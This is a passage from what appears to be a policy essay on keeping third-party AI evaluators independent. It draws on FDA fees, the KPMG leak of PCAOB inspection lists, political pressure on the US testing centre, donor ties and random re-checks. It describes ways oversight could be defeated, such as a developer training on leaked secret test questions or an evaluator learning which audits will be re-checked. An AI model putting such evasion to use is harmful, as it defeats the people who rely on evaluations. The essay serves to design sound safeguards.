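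Both sides could be right, because the fees paid for reviewers and industry got deadlines in return. Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn as recommending "more on staffing and less on deadlines", which they thought would keep reviews just as efficient. An AI levy could likewise pay for more evaluators without promising developers a date. Developers would probably resist, since a delay of a few months could last as long as a model's time as the best on the market. They would have less reason to resist if the evaluation didn't hold up the release, as under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, but then the evaluator would have less power to prevent harm.

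The fees haven't protected the agency from politics either. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 of the agency's jobs, nearly 20 per cent of its workforce.

### The audit overseer's leak and its political masters

The PCAOB oversees American companies' auditors, including the accounting firm KPMG. From 2015, KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and, through them, obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board was about to inspect. One source was a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits and altered some of the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC, the markets regulator, a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

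KPMG didn't choose its inspectors, and listed companies paid most of the board's costs, so separating payment from choice didn't prevent the leak. Something similar could easily happen in AI if an evaluator's employee left for a developer and took the secret test questions, which the developer could then use to train its next model. Evaluators could ban staff for a year or two from joining a developer they had tested, but this would make recruiting harder in a field with so few people.

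Politicians have more control over the board than the accounting firms do. The SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that protected them from removal without good cause. The board's chair changed in 2021 and 2025, each time soon after a new president took office. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. The SEC later cut the board's fee and its members' pay.

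A cut may be a response to overspending by the board rather than an attempt at capture. But an overseer that has narrowly escaped abolition has a strong reason not to make enemies. A body created by statute to assign AI evaluators would be in the same position, because the legislature could also abolish it.

### The White House and the American testing centre

The American government's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News. The report's sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from reprisals.

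The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. But a White House official had already given a reason for a similar change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

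The two reports are consistent, but both rely on unnamed officials, and neither shows that anyone changed a finding. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. More money would help, since the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre was already close to politics, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will.

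The centre's silence is more worrying than its reporting line, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened findings that it doesn't publish. In June, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress began asking about this in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House also withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. National security is a good reason to leave attack details out of a report, but a weaker reason to publish nothing.

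The centre also has nobody well placed to defend it. It hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director while keeping his main job.

Whoever influences the centre could also gain influence over private evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, one draft federal bill would have the centre license independent verification organisations, and the FRONTIER AI Act would give that job to the Commerce Department. An administration could then pressure an evaluator through its licence, even without funding it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to keep the licensing body outside government, citing ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. The White House would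 find a private body harder to direct, though the industry could win it over more easily.

### Donors, marriages and a shared outlook

Philanthropy protects evaluators from control by developers and governments, but it can leave them dependent on a few donors because funding for outside evaluation is already concentrated. Each donor's share of the funding matters more than the number of donors. An evaluator with ten donors can risk offending any one of them if they all give the same amount, but it can't risk offending a donor that provides 60 per cent of its money.

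Donor funding also doesn't remove personal ties between evaluators and developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives told Axios that the existing evaluators were too close to the leading developers.

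METR replies that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that the investigator was judging a spouse's organisation at the time, but it can't remove the appearance of a conflict afterwards. The usual rules wouldn't have helped. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the developer, but a seat on a non-profit's board isn't a shareholding. A better rule would also cover jobs and board seats, including any that a family member is negotiating.

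Evaluators and developers also respond, correctly, that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to testing models. But this is a reason to have someone from outside the field check their work.

Critics also make the broader charge that the evaluators all think alike. They associate several evaluators with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. An evaluator who holds that view has little reason to play down a dangerous result and might exaggerate one. They might also trust a developer because its leaders share the view.

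The larger effect is probably on what evaluators test. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation shouldn't be left to one "ideological camp" that concentrates on frontier companies and catastrophes. They concede that ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones, and that no design can remove values from evaluation. They recommend that evaluators state their value judgements openly and keep a record linking each finding to its evidence. Critics could then challenge the findings themselves instead of pointing to the evaluator's friendships.

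New evaluators would bring different blind spots. Eric Syphard, who runs the AI business of the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations neglect how often models write insecure code. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it gains from criticising other people's, but insecure code is the kind of ordinary problem that evaluators worried about catastrophe might miss. Using both METR and Booz Allen would be better than replacing one with the other, which would only replace one outlook with another.

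### Meta's Oversight Board and the next cheque

A company can also give up control of its money by putting it in a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Meta's first $130 million came to about $22 million a year. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust holds the members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must approve ending one. Meta therefore can't fire a member over an unwelcome ruling.

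The funder can still decline to renew the money, though it has topped up the trust periodically and the board announced more funding in May 2026. The board's reliance on these payments isn't evidence that it has softened any ruling. But the pressure would tend to grow as the money runs down, because a board with six months of funding left is less able to ignore a hint from its funder than one with five years left.

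A permanent endowment would solve the problem, but it would take about $540 million to produce $22 million a year indefinitely, assuming investments returned 4 per cent a year after inflation. That is roughly four times what Meta first put in. A cheaper method would be to top up the trust every year so that it always held enough money for five years. The company could still stop paying, but the board would have five years to find another funder.

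AI developers could also put their funding in a trust, as Meta did. Anthropic plans to invest much more in outside evaluation than Meta put in its trust, but Anthropic can change its plans. A trust would make it harder for a future chief executive to take the money back.

### Could large developers use evaluation to keep out rivals?

If every developer had to buy the same amount of evaluation, the cost would burden the smallest developers most, as a minimum levy would. A large developer might support such a rule for that reason alone.

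There is no good evidence yet that any AI developer has done this. The closest parallel is again in medicine, where Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, called for lower fees to reduce the barrier for small companies and academics. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* lists the 2025 fee as $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, plus an annual programme fee of just over $400,000. That is a lot for a start-up, but developing a drug usually costs far more, and the agency can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. The fees alone probably keep out few serious competitors.

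A shortage of evaluators could hinder smaller AI developers more than the price of an evaluation. If the largest developers signed most of the few hundred people who do this work to multi-year contracts, a smaller rival might be unable to find an evaluator. If the law also required an evaluation before release, the rival would have to wait, even if nobody had meant to obstruct it. A body that assigns evaluators to developers could prevent this by reserving some evaluators' time for smaller developers.

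Large developers could also gain from rules that are too weak. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Such a rule might appeal to a developer, which would get a certificate to show customers without having to fix anything.

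Laws that apply only to large developers, such as the one in Illinois, spare small ones most of the burden. A growing company could still face a sudden jump in costs when it crossed the threshold, so the requirements should rise gradually. Large developers may also support strict rules because they fear what a careless rival might do. One way to test their motive is to ask whether they would help pay for smaller developers' evaluations, since a company that only wanted an advantage would refuse.

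### Protections that have worked

Multi-year budgets make it harder to punish an evaluator for a single report. The FDA's fees last for five years at a time, and the law provides for a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks of spending. The PCAOB's budget lasts only one year. But five-year funding gives industry a chance to bargain at every renewal. A levy that continued until the legislature voted to change it would give developers less to bargain with.

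Having several funders with opposing interests can also protect an evaluator's independence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Kalkar and colleagues note that separate committees choose and review its research, independently of the sponsors and of each other. In 2000, the institute published a reanalysis of two disputed studies and confirmed their link between air pollution and early death, a finding car makers had little reason to welcome. This case is encouraging, though it doesn't prove that the method always works. An AI fund could combine a levy with public money and donations, and cap the share that any one source could provide.

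There is less direct evidence for publishing assignments, although Italy's random draws of municipal auditors from a public list worked well. If the assigning body published who got each job and why, outsiders could see whether an evaluator stopped getting work after a harsh report, or whether one firm was getting all the easiest developers.

Random re-checks have better support, because they were part of the system that cut false reporting in Gujarat. If a second team repeats a random fifth of all evaluations, an evaluator that writes ten lenient reports has only about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding a re-check. Kalkar and colleagues would also check the most consequential evaluations and those that attract credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments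 until the oversight body had reviewed its status.

The KPMG leak shows that this protection fails if an evaluator learns in advance which of its evaluations a second team will repeat, because it can be careful with those and lenient with the rest. The assigning body should therefore publish its assignments but keep the list of re-checks secret, even from most of its own staff, until each re-check begins.
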